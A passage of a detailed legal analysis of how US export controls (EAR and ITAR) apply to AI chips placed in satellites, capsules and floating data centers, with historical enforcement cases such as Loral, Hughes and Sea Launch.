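Suppose SpaceX buys 72 Rubin GPUs from Nvidia, installs them in a satellite in Texas and launches it from there. If TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, SpaceX needs no export licence for them at any point between the factory and orbit. Shipping them to Texas is not a reexport, because the shipment does not end in a foreign country. The installation is domestic, and the launch is not an export, a reexport or a transfer.

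SpaceX does need other permissions. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses the launch and can refuse a payload that would endanger national security or foreign policy interests. The FCC licenses the radio links. Neither agency applies the chip limits or BIS's country lists.

US-origin chips remain subject to the EAR in orbit. The status of Taiwanese-made chips outside the United States depends on the foreign direct product rule, which covers chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers. A launch is none of these, so a lawyer could argue that a Taiwanese-made chip leaves US jurisdiction at lift-off. The argument is weak, and it would fail as soon as someone wanted to send the chip to another country. It also wouldn't help SpaceX, an American company that is not trying to avoid BIS's jurisdiction.

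### Chips for a foreign satellite builder

When the satellite's builder is abroad, the chips have to get to its factory first. Take a German company that buys eight H100s from an American distributor, builds them into a satellite and launches it from New Zealand for a German operator:

1. The chips fly from Los Angeles to Munich. This is an export to Germany, which is on none of the country lists, so the chips need no licence on the basis of destination.
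2. The finished satellite travels from Germany to New Zealand. If it is subject to the EAR, this is a reexport.
3. The rocket takes off, and the launch exclusion applies.

Germany counts as the destination in the first step, not a transit stop, because the chips become part of a new product there. If the builder were in Singapore, the distributor would need a licence. If the chips came straight from Taiwan, the first step would be a reexport from Taiwan to Germany, with the same result.

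The second step is more complicated for spacecraft than for ordinary goods. In 2013, when a company asked which country a spacecraft is "destined to", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that there are two potential countries of ultimate destination: the country where the launch occurs and the country that will control the spacecraft afterwards. For the German operator, these are New Zealand and Germany. If the customer were Vietnamese, the destinations would be New Zealand and Vietnam, even though the satellite would never physically enter Vietnam. The vessel rule treats a ship's charterer in much the same way.

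Whether the EAR reach this second step depends partly on the price of the satellite. Eight H100s cost about $240,000, which is 1.2 per cent of the value of a $20 million satellite and far below the usual 25 per cent threshold for American content. Unless other American parts bring the total above 25 per cent, the German company could deliver the satellite to its Vietnamese customer without asking BIS. Seventy-two Rubin GPUs would be worth millions of dollars and could easily push the satellite over the threshold.

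The threshold does not help a builder that wants to deal with China if the satellite contains American spacecraft parts, because any amount of those parts brings the satellite under US export controls when the destination is a D:5 country, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies this rule to the country of launch as well as the country of control. An ordinary AI chip does not count as a spacecraft part, but many satellites contain at least one part that does. Under the headquarters test, the distributor also needs a licence to send the chips to Munich if it knows they are for a Chinese company's satellite.

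A company that launches a satellite from the country where it built it may not move the chips across a second border. For example, a Japanese company that takes a satellite from its factory to a launch site in southern Japan has not reexported the chips, and if it keeps the satellite for itself, it has not made an in-country transfer either. In that case, BIS could have required a licence only for the delivery of the chips to Japan.

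### A finished American satellite at a foreign launch site

An American company might instead build the satellite in California and ship it to New Zealand for launch. The export occurs when the satellite leaves the United States. BIS treats the launch country as a destination, so New Zealand is not just a transit stop. The country of control is the United States, which adds no requirement.

Launching from another country can therefore require a licence that launching from Florida would not. Controlled AI chips need a licence to go to Brazil, for example, which has a launch site at Alcântara. An American operator might be able to use the exclusion for American companies, but it would also have to satisfy the rules for the satellite itself. The next section explains those rules and the ban on Chinese launches.

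A satellite can spend weeks at a launch site among foreign engineers, and the US government worries about what they might learn there. For launches outside NATO and a group of other close allies, an application to export a satellite must therefore include:

- a plan approved by the Defense Department for protecting the technology;
- a plan approved by the National Security Agency for protecting the encryption, though for both plans evidence of continuing talks will do at first;
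- evidence that the Defense Department will monitor the launch.

For launches by allies, the applicant can submit a Defense Department document stating that these measures are unnecessary. India, which sells commercial launches, is neither in NATO nor formally a major ally under these rules, so a launch there requires all of the measures.

BIS first applied these conditions to exports "to a country" in either group. The Federal Register's *Clarifications and Corrections to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) changed the wording to "for launch in or by a country", which also covers a country that launches its rocket from somewhere else. The note to the vessel rule clearly applies to a platform in international waters, since it was written for that case.

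Under the ITAR, an American also needs the State Department's authorisation to help a foreign company fit a satellite to a rocket or investigate a failed launch, because such help counts as a defence service. This applies regardless of who owns the satellite or where it was built.

### Chips that come back from orbit

So far, operators of computing satellites have shown little interest in getting the chips back. Most satellites in low orbit eventually burn up in the atmosphere. But some spacecraft launched from one country already land in another. In 2025 the American company Varda, which makes materials in orbit, began landing capsules in South Australia after launching them from California.

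Suppose such a capsule carried ten H100s. The launch exclusion would cover their launch, but neither it nor the statute clearly covers their return. Congress provided that a launch is not an export and that a reentry is not an import, but it did not exempt a landing in a foreign country from counting as an export.

If the company planned the Australian landing from the start, the natural view is that it exported ten chips from California to Australia, because the phrase "in any manner" is broad enough to include a capsule. The company should therefore settle the licence question before launch.

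The opposing argument is that the launch that took the chips out of the United States is not legally an export and the descent does not start from any country, so the descent is neither an export from the United States nor a reexport from a foreign country. The argument is stronger if the company chose the landing site only after launch, perhaps years later. It is weaker if the capsule took off from New Zealand, because the definition of a reexport does not mention the route between the two foreign countries.

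BIS would have good reason to reject this argument, since otherwise anyone with a capsule could deliver chips to a listed country without a licence. Even if the argument succeeded, it would cover only the descent, and sending the chips on from Australia to a third country would be an ordinary reexport. Smuggling chips this way makes no financial sense at present, because space on a returning capsule costs far more than the chips.

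### Sending software and data to a satellite

An orbital data center constantly receives commands, software and customers' files. The EAR's definition of an export includes a "transmission" out of the United States, and a radio signal from Texas to a satellite leaves the country. The launch exclusion is unlikely to cover these uploads, because sending a file isn't normally called launching it. An upload can therefore be an export in principle.

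Very few uploads will need a licence, mainly because few contain information that the EAR control. The EAR control information that counts as "technology", which is roughly what someone needs to know to develop, make or use a product. A photograph or a question for a chatbot is not technology in this sense. The control on the weights of advanced AI models ended along with the AI Diffusion Rule.

The special controls on spacecraft technology do not cover routine signals to and from a spacecraft, as long as the signals contain only information about its health, status or function, or raw readings from its sensors. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this after satellite companies asked about it in 2013. The controls also exclude know-how for standard manoeuvres, such as raising the orbit, but they do cover repair know-how. If a satellite's American manufacturer works out a fix for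 a fault that goes beyond established procedures, explaining the fix to a foreign operator can require a licence.

For the uploads that do contain controlled technology or software, such as advanced chip-design programs, the answer depends on who receives them:

| Route of the signal | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Texas to California by way of a satellite | Not an export, if the recipient is not a foreign person |
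| Texas to Norway by way of a satellite | An export to Norway |
| Texas to an American company's own satellite | Perhaps an export on paper, but to no country on any list |
| Texas to a Norwegian company's satellite | Safest to treat as an export to Norway |

The last two rows are inferences from the definitions, which do not mention computers in orbit.

Encryption offers a more reliable exemption. Under section 734.18, sending or storing technology or software is not an export if four conditions hold. The technology or software must be unclassified. It must be encrypted end to end, so that it stays unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient and no third party has the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a US government standard or be equally effective. Finally, the data must not be intentionally stored in a D:5 country. Data stored on a satellite that passes over China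 several times a day meets this last condition, because no country's territory extends into orbit.

The exemption works well for a satellite that relays or stores files. For example, an American chip designer could keep an encrypted backup of its design software on a foreign company's satellite, provided the operator has no key. The exemption works much less well for computing, because a processor generally has to decrypt a program before running it. BIS lets data be unencrypted inside the sender's or the recipient's own protected network, but it calls this an "in-country" security boundary, and a satellite is not in a country. A company that wants to run controlled software in orbit would do better to rely on the operator's identity than on the exemption.

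BIS's remote-access rule, covered in a later section, separately addresses whether a customer may use the chips from the ground.

### Whether the exclusion leaves a hole

The launch exclusion appears to leave a large gap in the controls, because it allows controlled AI chips to leave the United States by the million without a licence application. The usual reply is that the controls already served their purpose while the chips were on the ground, and that the satellite's operator is still subject to US law.

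Export controls usually apply to foreign projects on the ground, before launch. A company abroad has to obtain its chips before it can launch them, and nearly all advanced chips are subject to the EAR. The exclusion covers only the launch itself, so delivering the chips to the builder is still usually an export or a reexport, with a country and an end user that BIS can check.

When an American company launches chips from the United States, as in the SpaceX example, BIS has no opportunity to require a licence before they reach orbit. Control of the chips therefore depends entirely on the operator. This is fairly reliable when the operator is American, because the company has staff, ground stations and bank accounts in the United States. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite also keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit. The chips are harder to divert than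 they would be in a warehouse, since nobody can remove and resell them. If SpaceX keeps control of the satellite, the chips are about as accessible to China as they would be in Texas, and the remaining question is who may rent them.

The reply is weakest when an American company sells a satellite to a foreign customer and launches it from American soil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats some sales of spacecraft as exports, even if the spacecraft never goes to the buyer's country. But for most satellites, this applies only if the buyer is in a D:5 country or is a national of one. The rule therefore covers a sale to a company in Beijing but not to one in Abu Dhabi, because the United Arab Emirates is in D:4, not D:5.

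Suppose the Abu Dhabi company wants 72 Rubin GPUs. If Nvidia ships them to a data center in the Emirates, it needs a licence. If an American manufacturer puts them in a satellite, sells it to the company and launches it from Florida, there seems to be no export, because the sale is outside the definition and the launch is excluded. The company could then run the chips from its own control room. BIS's statement that the country of control is a destination does not obviously create a licence requirement, since it explains where an export or reexport is going, and here there is neither. The same reasoning applies to a buyer in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia.

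This gap is real but so far theoretical, and a buyer could not count on it. The FAA could object to the payload, and the manufacturer might need a licence for technology it shares with the customer during the project. The statute protects only the launch, so BIS could also close the gap without Congress by extending its definition of an export to cover sales of satellites with controlled AI chips to buyers in D:1 and D:4 countries. BIS would probably need Congress to change the law to make the launch itself an export.

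## Export rules for the satellite that carries the chips

A satellite has its own export classification, and for most destinations its rules are stricter than those for the chips inside it. An American company needs no destination-based licence to ship H100s to Germany, but it needs a licence or a licence exception to ship a finished satellite there, even one with no AI chips on board.

### Category XV and entry 9A515

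The State Department controls the most sensitive spacecraft under Category XV of the US Munitions List, the list of military items in the ITAR. BIS controls nearly all other spacecraft under entry 9A515 of its Commerce Control List. Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department when the government drew up the current lists, says exporters should check Category XV first, then 9A515, then the entries for other goods.

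A commercial purpose does not keep a satellite out of Category XV, which depends mainly on what the satellite can do. Among others, the category covers satellites that:

- detect and track moving objects on their own, in real time, with cameras, radar or lasers;
- gather signals intelligence;
- attack other satellites or targets on the ground;
- provide navigation signals;
- carry certain telescopes with an opening wider than 50 centimetres.

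An orbital data center that only runs customers' software does none of these things, so it normally falls under paragraph 9A515.a.5, which covers every satellite that is neither in Category XV nor in one of the entry's more specific paragraphs. The current wording comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), an interim rule of October 2024. The specific paragraphs cover some satellites with smaller telescopes, infrared sensors or radar, and craft that service other spacecraft. A robot that replaced failed servers in orbit would fall under the servicing paragraph, a.4, while the data center it visited would stay in a.5.

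A camera is the most likely reason for a data center to fall under Category XV. A satellite that uses its own camera and GPUs to find ships and follow them in real time may well count as tracking objects autonomously. This is less clear if the pictures arrive by laser link from another company's satellite, because the data center then has no imaging system of its own. A company in doubt can ask the State Department for a formal ruling.

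Category XV also covers satellites designed to work together as one "virtual satellite", if the group has a function that would put a single satellite in the category. Google's planned cluster of 81 satellites would work together as one computer, but computing is not among those functions.

Customers may want to put their own instruments on board. A 9A515 satellite stays under the EAR even with certain military payloads built in, but the ITAR still apply to technical data about those payloads, and removing one requires the State Department's permission.

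### Where a satellite needs a licence

BIS requires a licence to send an a.5 satellite to any country except Australia, Britain and Canada. The exemption for Australia and Britain comes from AUKUS, their security pact with the United States (Mannino and Perry, *U.S. space export controls*, 2026).

Exporters can often ship without applying for a licence by using License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization). The exporter first tells the recipient how the item is classified and gets the recipient's signed statement accepting the conditions. For an a.5 satellite, STA is available for Country Group A:5, a list of nearly 40 close partners that includes Germany, Japan and New Zealand. It is not available for Brazil or Singapore. An American company that wants to launch from Alcântara, in Brazil, therefore needs a licence for the satellite, even if the exclusion for American companies covers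 the chips.

In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into group A:5. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, described the change as loosening controls on commercial satellites as well as military goods. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that the underlying licence requirements remain. Some private companies in the Emirates, particularly in AI and space, also need BIS's approval before they get the main benefits, and BIS has yet to define the new approval process.

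Parts have their own paragraphs in 9A515, and the requirements vary widely.

| Item shipped on its own | Entry | Where it needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3A090 | Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, Macau and five other countries |
| Computing satellite | 9A515.a.5 | Everywhere except Australia, Britain and Canada |
| Spacecraft chip with the highest radiation resistance | 9A515.d | Everywhere except Australia, Britain and Canada |
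| Spacecraft chip with somewhat lower resistance | 9A515.e | Everywhere except about 40 countries |
| Solar array designed for a satellite | 9A515.x | Everywhere except about 40 countries |
| Radiator or battery designed for a satellite | 9A515.y | China, Russia, Venezuela and countries under certain sanctions |

An orbital data center is mostly solar arrays, radiators, batteries and power equipment, so much of its hardware can cross borders more easily than the finished satellite or the GPUs.

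### An ordinary GPU inside a satellite

Under an interpretation in section 770.2 of the EAR, a licence for a complete machine also covers the parts inside it, provided they are normal and usual components of such a machine and the exporter did not build them in to evade a licence requirement. Once an H100 is installed in a satellite, the exporter therefore classifies the satellite as a whole. An H100 shipped separately to the launch site is still a 3A090 item.

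Seventy-two GPUs are normal components of a satellite built for computing. They would be much harder to explain in a small weather satellite, particularly if the buyer had no plans to launch it.

Building chips into a satellite usually makes the rules stricter, but it may also take the chips outside the headquarters test. That test applies to controlled AI chips under 3A090 and 4A090, and to the .z paragraphs that BIS added to some other entries. The October 2024 text of 9A515, the satellite entry, has no .z paragraph. Suppose a Chinese company's British subsidiary orders eight H100s for delivery in Britain. The seller needs a licence because of where the parent is headquartered. If the subsidiary instead orders an American satellite with eight H100s inside, the headquarters test does not apply on a literal reading, and exporting the satellite to Britain needs no licence.

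This would be a poor way to obtain chips. BIS counts the country that will control a spacecraft as a destination, so the seller would need to be sure that the parent company would not control the spacecraft from China. Congress has also barred exports of satellites to anyone acting for a company in China.

Paragraph 9A515.x covers parts "specially designed" for spacecraft but excludes microelectronic circuits, so a GPU stays in 3A090 even if its maker sells it only to satellite builders. That exclusion doesn't cover servers, so the server that Nvidia announced for SpaceX's satellites, with its fold-out radiators, could be both a 4A090 computer and a 9A515.x spacecraft part. Entry 9A004 supports the second classification because it describes on-board equipment for processing payload data and directs exporters to 9A515 for the licence requirements.

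The definition of "specially designed" excludes some parts that are equivalent in form and performance to ordinary commercial ones. It is unlikely to exclude a server with a new shape and its own cooling system. If 9A515 takes priority, as it does in Wolf's order of review, the server needs a licence for export to Chile, for example, while the land version does not. A manufacturer can ask BIS to classify the server before selling it abroad.

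### Radiation-hardened chips

Radiation gradually damages chips in orbit, and a single particle can disrupt or destroy one. Engineers measure the cumulative exposure as a total dose, in rads. Paragraph 9A515.d covers only chips that can withstand a total dose of 500,000 rads and also meet all four of its other limits, which concern sudden bursts of radiation, neutrons, and errors caused by individual particles.

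Paragraph 9A515.e covers two kinds of chip that fall short of the standard in paragraph .d. One can withstand between 100,000 and 500,000 rads and resists destructive failures from very energetic particles. The other can withstand at least 500,000 rads but fails to meet one or more of the remaining limits in .d. Paragraph .e applies only to chips specially designed for spacecraft, and .d applies only to chips specially designed for spacecraft or certain military items. Entry 3A001 covers many other hardened chips.

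The chips that companies plan to use in low orbit are far below these limits. Google exposed one of its AI chips to a proton beam and saw no permanent failure from the accumulated dose up to 15,000 rads, the highest level it tested. That is less than a sixth of the lowest threshold in paragraph .e, but about 20 times the dose that Google expects behind shielding over five years. A company can therefore use a fast commercial chip in low orbit and correct its occasional errors, so it has little reason to pay for a hardened one.

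The manufacturer's claims about a chip also matter, because both paragraphs apply to chips "rated, certified, or otherwise specified or described" as meeting the limits. A chip designed for space does not fall under them merely because it survives a launch and works for several years. A GPU would fall under paragraph .e if its manufacturer designed it for satellites and advertised it as meeting that paragraph's limits.

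The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarification of Controls on Radiation Hardened Integrated Circuits* (2024) covers chips from ordinary commercial production lines that the US government buys or tests. Such a chip keeps its classification even if it passes the government's radiation test, provided its maker did not design or rate it to meet the limits for other customers and any commercial testing used standard methods. If a factory adds special production steps to sell hardened chips generally, it has to reassess the chips and the technology.

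Under the same rule, a radiation-hardened chip does not by itself make the computer containing it a radiation-hardened computer. If a satellite builder put a hardened controller beside 72 ordinary GPUs, the controller alone would not change the server's classification.

### Exports and technical help under the ITAR

The ITAR define an export more broadly than a shipment. Launching a satellite is not an export under them either, but each of the following is:

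- sending an item on the Munitions List out of the United States;
- giving a foreign person controlled technical data, even inside the United States;
- transferring the registration, control or ownership of an ITAR satellite to a foreign person;
- performing a defence service for a foreign person, in the United States or abroad.

An Abu Dhabi company could use a gap in the rules to buy an ordinary computing satellite launched from Florida. The provision on transfers closes that gap for Category XV satellites. The State Department would have to authorise the sale of one wherever the buyer was based, even if the satellite stayed on American soil until launch.

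A defence service is, broadly, help or training in designing, making, repairing, operating or using a military item. Most help with a 9A515 satellite is therefore not a defence service. The exception is help with rocket integration and failed launches, including planning and support at the launch site.

Suppose an American engineer works on a commercial computing satellite that an Indian rocket will launch. The engineer needs the State Department's authorisation to help the Indian company attach the satellite to the rocket. After launch, showing an Indian customer how to run a language model on the satellite's GPUs is not a defence service. The engineer would need the State Department's authorisation again to help a foreign company operate a Category XV satellite.

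### The Loral and Hughes cases

The rules on failed launches go back to the 1990s, when American companies sent commercial satellites to China for launch on Long March rockets. Rockets carrying Hughes-built satellites failed in December 1992 and January 1995. In February 1996, another rocket, carrying a Loral-built satellite, veered off course seconds after lift-off and hit a hillside, killing at least six people by the official Chinese count.

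Insurers wanted to know what had gone wrong before they covered further launches. Hughes engineers helped analyse the earlier failures. After the 1996 crash, Loral led a committee that reviewed the Chinese investigation, then sent the committee's report to China without a State Department licence. Satellite launchers and long-range missiles share much of their technology, so advice that makes one more reliable can also improve the other.

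Congressional investigators concluded that China had gained valuable missile information, while China said it had needed no help. In 2002 Loral agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend $6 million on compliance. AP/KWMU (2003) reported a $32 million settlement with Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business. The companies accepted that Hughes should have obtained a licence before giving China any analysis related to the rockets.

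Lockheed Martin had settled a similar case in 2000, over a report it gave China's launch industry. According to the Arms Control Association, the company agreed to pay $8 million in fines and spend $5 million on security, including a computer system to track the technical help it gave foreigners. In all three cases, the government had approved the export of the satellites for launch, so its main concern was what engineers had told their Chinese counterparts.

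Congress nevertheless responded by changing who licensed satellite exports. The Clinton administration had finished moving the licensing of commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department in 1996. In October 1998 Congress ordered all commercial satellites and related items onto the State Department's Munitions List, and the change took effect in March 1999. Ordinary television satellites and their parts then came under the same export rules as spy satellites.

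American manufacturers complained that these rules drove customers to European competitors, some of which advertised satellites with no ITAR-controlled parts. In January 2013 Congress again let the president move satellites off the Munitions List. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) rewrote Category XV to specify more precisely which spacecraft it covered. BIS created entry 9A515 for most of the rest, but the State Department kept control of help with fitting satellites to rockets and investigating failed launches.

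### The ban on launches from China

The 2013 law still bars sending satellites and related items under the EAR to China, North Korea or any country that the United States designates as a state sponsor of terrorism. The ban covers exports to those countries' governments and to anyone in those countries or acting for them. It also covers launches from those countries, and launches elsewhere on their rockets. The president can waive the ban in an individual case if doing so is in the national interest and Congress receives notice. An older law, passed after the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, separately suspends licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets unless the president reports to Congress that an exception is in the national interest.

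Under its licensing policy, BIS refuses applications to send 9A515 items to China, and it applies the State Department's arms embargo policy to other D:5 countries. Since January 2026 an exporter has had a chance of getting a licence to send an H100 to a data center in Shanghai, but has practically no chance if the same chip is inside an American satellite.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* (2015), the zero threshold for American spacecraft parts in foreign satellites bound for D:5 countries covers only the parts in paragraphs .a to .x. For the less sensitive parts in paragraph .y, the threshold is zero if the satellite is bound for China or a few heavily sanctioned countries, and there is no limit for other destinations.

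Suppose the German company with eight H100s in its satellite also uses one American radiator designed for satellites. The company then needs BIS's permission to launch from China, because the radiator falls under paragraph .y. If it launched from Vietnam, the radiator would not count towards the usual 25 per cent threshold.

A builder that uses no American spacecraft parts could keep the finished satellite outside the EAR, but it is unclear whether the H100s would count as "related items" under the statutory ban. The builder would also have to trust its suppliers about which parts are controlled. In the 2000s the European company Thales Alenia Space sold satellites for launch from China on the understanding that they contained no ITAR parts. Some parts from the American supplier Aeroflex turned out to be under the ITAR, and in 2013 Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million settlement with the State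 Department.

Cambodia left the list of D:5 countries in February 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The zero threshold for D:5 therefore no longer applies to Cambodia, but it remains in D:1, and controlled AI chips still need a licence to go there.

### The October 2024 space rules

On 23 October 2024, BIS and the State Department published four rules, two effective immediately and two only proposed. Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024) describes them as the first major update since 2014.

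BIS's final rule removed the licence requirement for certain remote-sensing and servicing spacecraft going to Australia, Britain and Canada. Its interim rule helped ordinary satellite builders more, by removing the requirement for parts in paragraph .x, such as solar arrays, going to about 40 countries. It also moved many common parts to paragraph .y. The Commerce Department's *Public Briefing on Revisions to Space-Related Export Controls* (2024) estimated that the two rules would eliminate 490 licence applications a year, 400 of them through the interim rule.

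BIS also proposed a new licence exception for commercial space activities, known as CSA, but it would not help a commercial data center much. CSA would cover listed programmes of official space agencies, and crewed spacecraft for tourism and research, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS and DDTC Announce New Rules to Modernize Space-Related Export Controls*. The listed programmes include NASA's planned Lunar Gateway station and Mars Sample Return.

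The State Department's proposal would move some items from the Munitions List to BIS's list and add matching exemptions to the ITAR. It would also define several terms, including "real-time", which could make it easier to decide when a satellite with a camera counts as tracking objects. BIS proposed a broader paragraph for servicing craft and spacecraft that manoeuvre close to others, so companies that plan to fly satellites in tight clusters would need to check the final wording.

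Neither proposal seems to have become final by early December 2026. Mannino and Perry still described both as proposals in February. The State Department's (2025) revision of the Munitions List, which took effect that September, came from a separate rulemaking.

The White House budget office received a new version of BIS's interim rule for review on 15 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The government's published agenda describes the project as finalising the October 2024 changes, so the new version may not include CSA. BIS does not appear to have published it yet, and the existing interim rule remains in force.

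The interim rule also added the note on launch platforms in international waters to the vessel rule. Companies had asked how the EAR treated rocket launches and landings at sea. One complained that an American company seemed to need a licence to take its own spacecraft out to sea, even with no foreigner involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied by citing its definitions of "United States" and "export" and the new note, which it said addressed the issue "primarily as it relates to spacecraft and related items".

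This favours the narrow reading, under which the note does not cover a floating data center. But the word "primarily" means other goods could be included, and BIS also wrote more generally about addressing exports to international waters.

### Sea Launch

The best-known company to launch from international waters was Sea Launch, a venture of Boeing, the Russian company Energia, Ukrainian rocket makers and the Norwegian shipbuilder Kvaerner. Its launch platform, Odyssey, flew the Liberian flag. The partners brought Ukrainian and Russian rocket stages to Long Beach, California, and attached the satellites there. They then sailed to the equator in the Pacific, where the Earth's rotation adds the most speed to a rocket.

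Boeing needed the State Department's approval long before the first voyage, because its engineers had to exchange technical information with foreign rocket makers. The approval set conditions on those exchanges. Congressional sources told the Associated Press (1998) that Boeing had shared information with Energia and the Ukrainian company Yuzhnoye without a State Department representative present. The department alleged more than 200 violations, according to Aviation Week's *$10-Million Fine Clears Sea Launch for Restart*.

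The State Department suspended its approval on 27 July 1998 and restored it on 30 September, after Boeing agreed to a civil settlement. Boeing (1998) announced that it had paid a fine, part of which the department had suspended so the company could spend the money on compliance over three years. The announcement did not give the total, which Gregson (1998) reported as $10 million in *BOEING FINED $10M IN SEA LAUNCH PROBE*. Sea Launch made its first flight in March 1999.

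The Liberian flag and the launch site on the high seas did not help Boeing, because the alleged violations concerned information its staff had given to foreign partners. The State Department could stop the American part of a $500 million project for two months without boarding a ship or finding missing hardware. It could do this because the project depended on Boeing, and Boeing depended on the US government for much of its other business.

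The same method would work less well against a floating data center. Engineers must exchange a lot of sensitive information to fit a satellite to a foreign rocket, but a data center operator can buy finished servers and run them with ordinary manuals and software. An American who helps a Norwegian company install GPUs on a barge is not normally performing a defense service.

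## Changes of owner, operator, flag or use after delivery

A chip stays subject to the EAR after it reaches its first buyer, and every later reexport or in-country transfer needs the same checks as the first delivery, under the rules in force on the day of the move. When the Bureau of Industry and Security took over regulation of most commercial satellites from the State Department in 2014, companies asked about hardware that had left the United States years before. The bureau replied that its rules applied to every item subject to the EAR, wherever it was and whenever it had left. An operator that acquired H100s in Japan in 2025 would need a licence to move them to Malaysia now, unless the exclusion for American companies applies.

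If the first delivery needed a licence, BIS could also have attached conditions to it, such as a ban on resale. Chips that shipped without a licence carry no such conditions, so the controls can reach a later change only if it counts as a reexport or a transfer.

### Barges that cross borders

A reexport can occur without a sale or a new user. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers "sending or taking" an item from one foreign country to another "in any manner". A company that tows its own barge from Busan to a Malaysian port takes the barge's servers from South Korea to Malaysia, even if nobody unloads them.

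A long stay on the high seas probably makes no difference. Suppose the barge leaves Busan, works in the middle of the Pacific for two years and then enters Malaysian waters. South Korea is still the last country the chips were in, and the definition sets no time limit and does not mention the route. The operator could argue, though, that the chips did not arrive from any country.

The argument is stronger if the barge took on its servers in Texas. The servers had not been in a foreign country before they reached Malaysia, so their arrival is not a move from one foreign country to another. If the operator planned the Malaysian stop from the start, the departure from Texas was an export to Malaysia. If the plan came later, neither the definition of an export nor that of a reexport clearly covers the arrival. BIS would probably answer that the chips still went from the United States to Malaysia,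 and that "in any manner" in the definition of an export covers a slow route.

Short visits can also be hard to classify. A barge that refuels in Singapore on its way to Norway counts as going to Norway, because Singapore is only a transit stop. But a barge that refuels there and returns to the high seas has no destination country, so the transit provision doesn't clearly apply. The operator would be safer treating the visit as a reexport to Singapore.

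### New charterers and new flags on the high seas

An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user "within the same foreign country". This definition is easy to apply in Singapore's harbour. If a Norwegian company hands over its barge there to an Indonesian charterer that will run the servers, the end user changes within Singapore, and the transfer needs a licence.

On the high seas, the same handover happens outside any country. A flag state has jurisdiction over its ships, but that does not put them within the country. If it did, a Liberian-registered barge would be in Liberia, and a new charterer would be a new end user within Liberia. In *Cunard Steamship Co. v. Mellon* (1923), a case about alcohol on ships during Prohibition, the Supreme Court called the old idea that a ship is part of its flag state's territory "a figure of speech, a metaphor" and held that American ships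 on the high seas were not American territory for the purposes of the ban.

The note to the vessel rule doesn't fill the gap either, even if it covers data centers. It assigns a country to shipments that go to a platform or facility in international waters, but it does not treat chips already on board as moving from Norway to China when a Chinese company takes over the charter.

Changing a ship's flag has even less effect. The servers stay where they are and the same company uses them, so there is neither a shipment nor a new end user. BIS has written a rule under which a change of registration can trigger export controls for spacecraft but has written none for ships, and a court would probably give weight to that difference.

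| Change | In a foreign harbour | On the high seas |
|---|---|---|
| The barge moves to another country's waters | Reexport | Reexport, if it last left a foreign country |
| A new charterer takes over the servers | In-country transfer | Probably neither |
| The barge gets a new flag | Neither | Neither |
| Another company buys the operator's shares | Probably neither | Probably neither |

The last row applies on land too. If a Chinese company buys all the shares of a Norwegian operator, the operator remains the end user and the chips haven't moved. If the new parent decides what the servers compute, BIS could argue that the parent is the real end user. Otherwise, the purchase is hard to describe as a transfer.

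An operator can't use this gap to plan around the rules, though. If the supplier knows at delivery that a Chinese company will take over the barge a month later, the chips are for the Chinese company from the start, and the first shipment needs a licence. The gap helps only a buyer whose plans really changed, or a seller who can credibly deny knowing about the planned takeover. The gap is also temporary, because servers break and go out of date, and each batch of replacements is a new shipment to whoever runs the barge by then.

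BIS could close the gap by adding floating data centers to the definition it already uses for spacecraft.

### Selling a satellite in orbit

A satellite can change hands without moving to another country, so BIS counts some handovers as exports in themselves. Under section 734.13(a)(3), it is an export when a person in the United States transfers the registration, control or ownership of a spacecraft that is subject to the EAR, in either of two cases:

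- The spacecraft is not eligible for License Exception STA, which BIS explains as meaning craft that service, supply or assemble other spacecraft, and the recipient is in, or a national of, any other country.
- It is any other spacecraft, and the recipient is in, or a national of, a D:5 country.

Section 734.14(a)(3) treats the same handovers as reexports when the person making them is outside the United States. A German company that owns an American-built satellite therefore has to check the same two cases as an American one. Any one of the three changes is enough. For example, a seller who keeps the title but gives a company in Beijing the ability to steer the satellite has transferred control.

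BIS's explanation of the first case mentions only servicing craft, but some imaging satellites are also ineligible for STA. A company selling one of these satellites shouldn't rely on the explanation.

Suppose a company in Riyadh offers to buy a satellite with 72 Rubin GPUs that an American company launched from Florida and has run for a year. Like the sale to an Abu Dhabi company before launch, this sale would not be an export, because Saudi Arabia is not in D:5 and the satellite doesn't service other spacecraft. It can't be an in-country transfer either, because the satellite isn't in a country.

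The previous definition would have covered this sale. In a 2014 reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its reexport definition as including the transfer of a satellite's registration or operational control from a resident of one country to a resident of another. BIS also warned that this part of the definition had gone unused since 1999 and would need refinement as new business patterns appeared. The limit to D:5 countries for ordinary spacecraft appears in text from June 2016, long before anyone planned to put AI servers in orbit.

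The Riyadh company would still have trouble taking over without any American permission. If the satellite has an American radio licence, the FCC must approve the transfer of that licence. Entry 9A515 covers ground stations as well as spacecraft, and a related entry, 9D515, covers software designed for them. Sending a ground station or this software to Saudi Arabia is an ordinary export. The buyer could avoid part of this by letting the American company keep operating the satellite and telling it what to run. The buyer would still own the chips and get their output.

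If the satellite were instead a robot that replaced failed servers on other satellites, the sale to Riyadh would need authorisation from BIS. It would be an export because the buyer is in another country.

The second buyer is a company registered in Luxembourg that belongs to a Chinese group. Section 734.13(a)(3) refers to persons "in" a D:5 country and to its nationals, but does not mention parent companies. The best clue to how BIS decides where a company belongs is again from 2014, when it told a satellite company that it would look at a corporation's country of residence, such as where it is incorporated or has its main place of business. The buyer would count as a Luxembourg company if its engineers, managers and control room were in Luxembourg, but might well not if it had only a registered address there and all its staff in Beijing, because its main place of business would then be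 in China.

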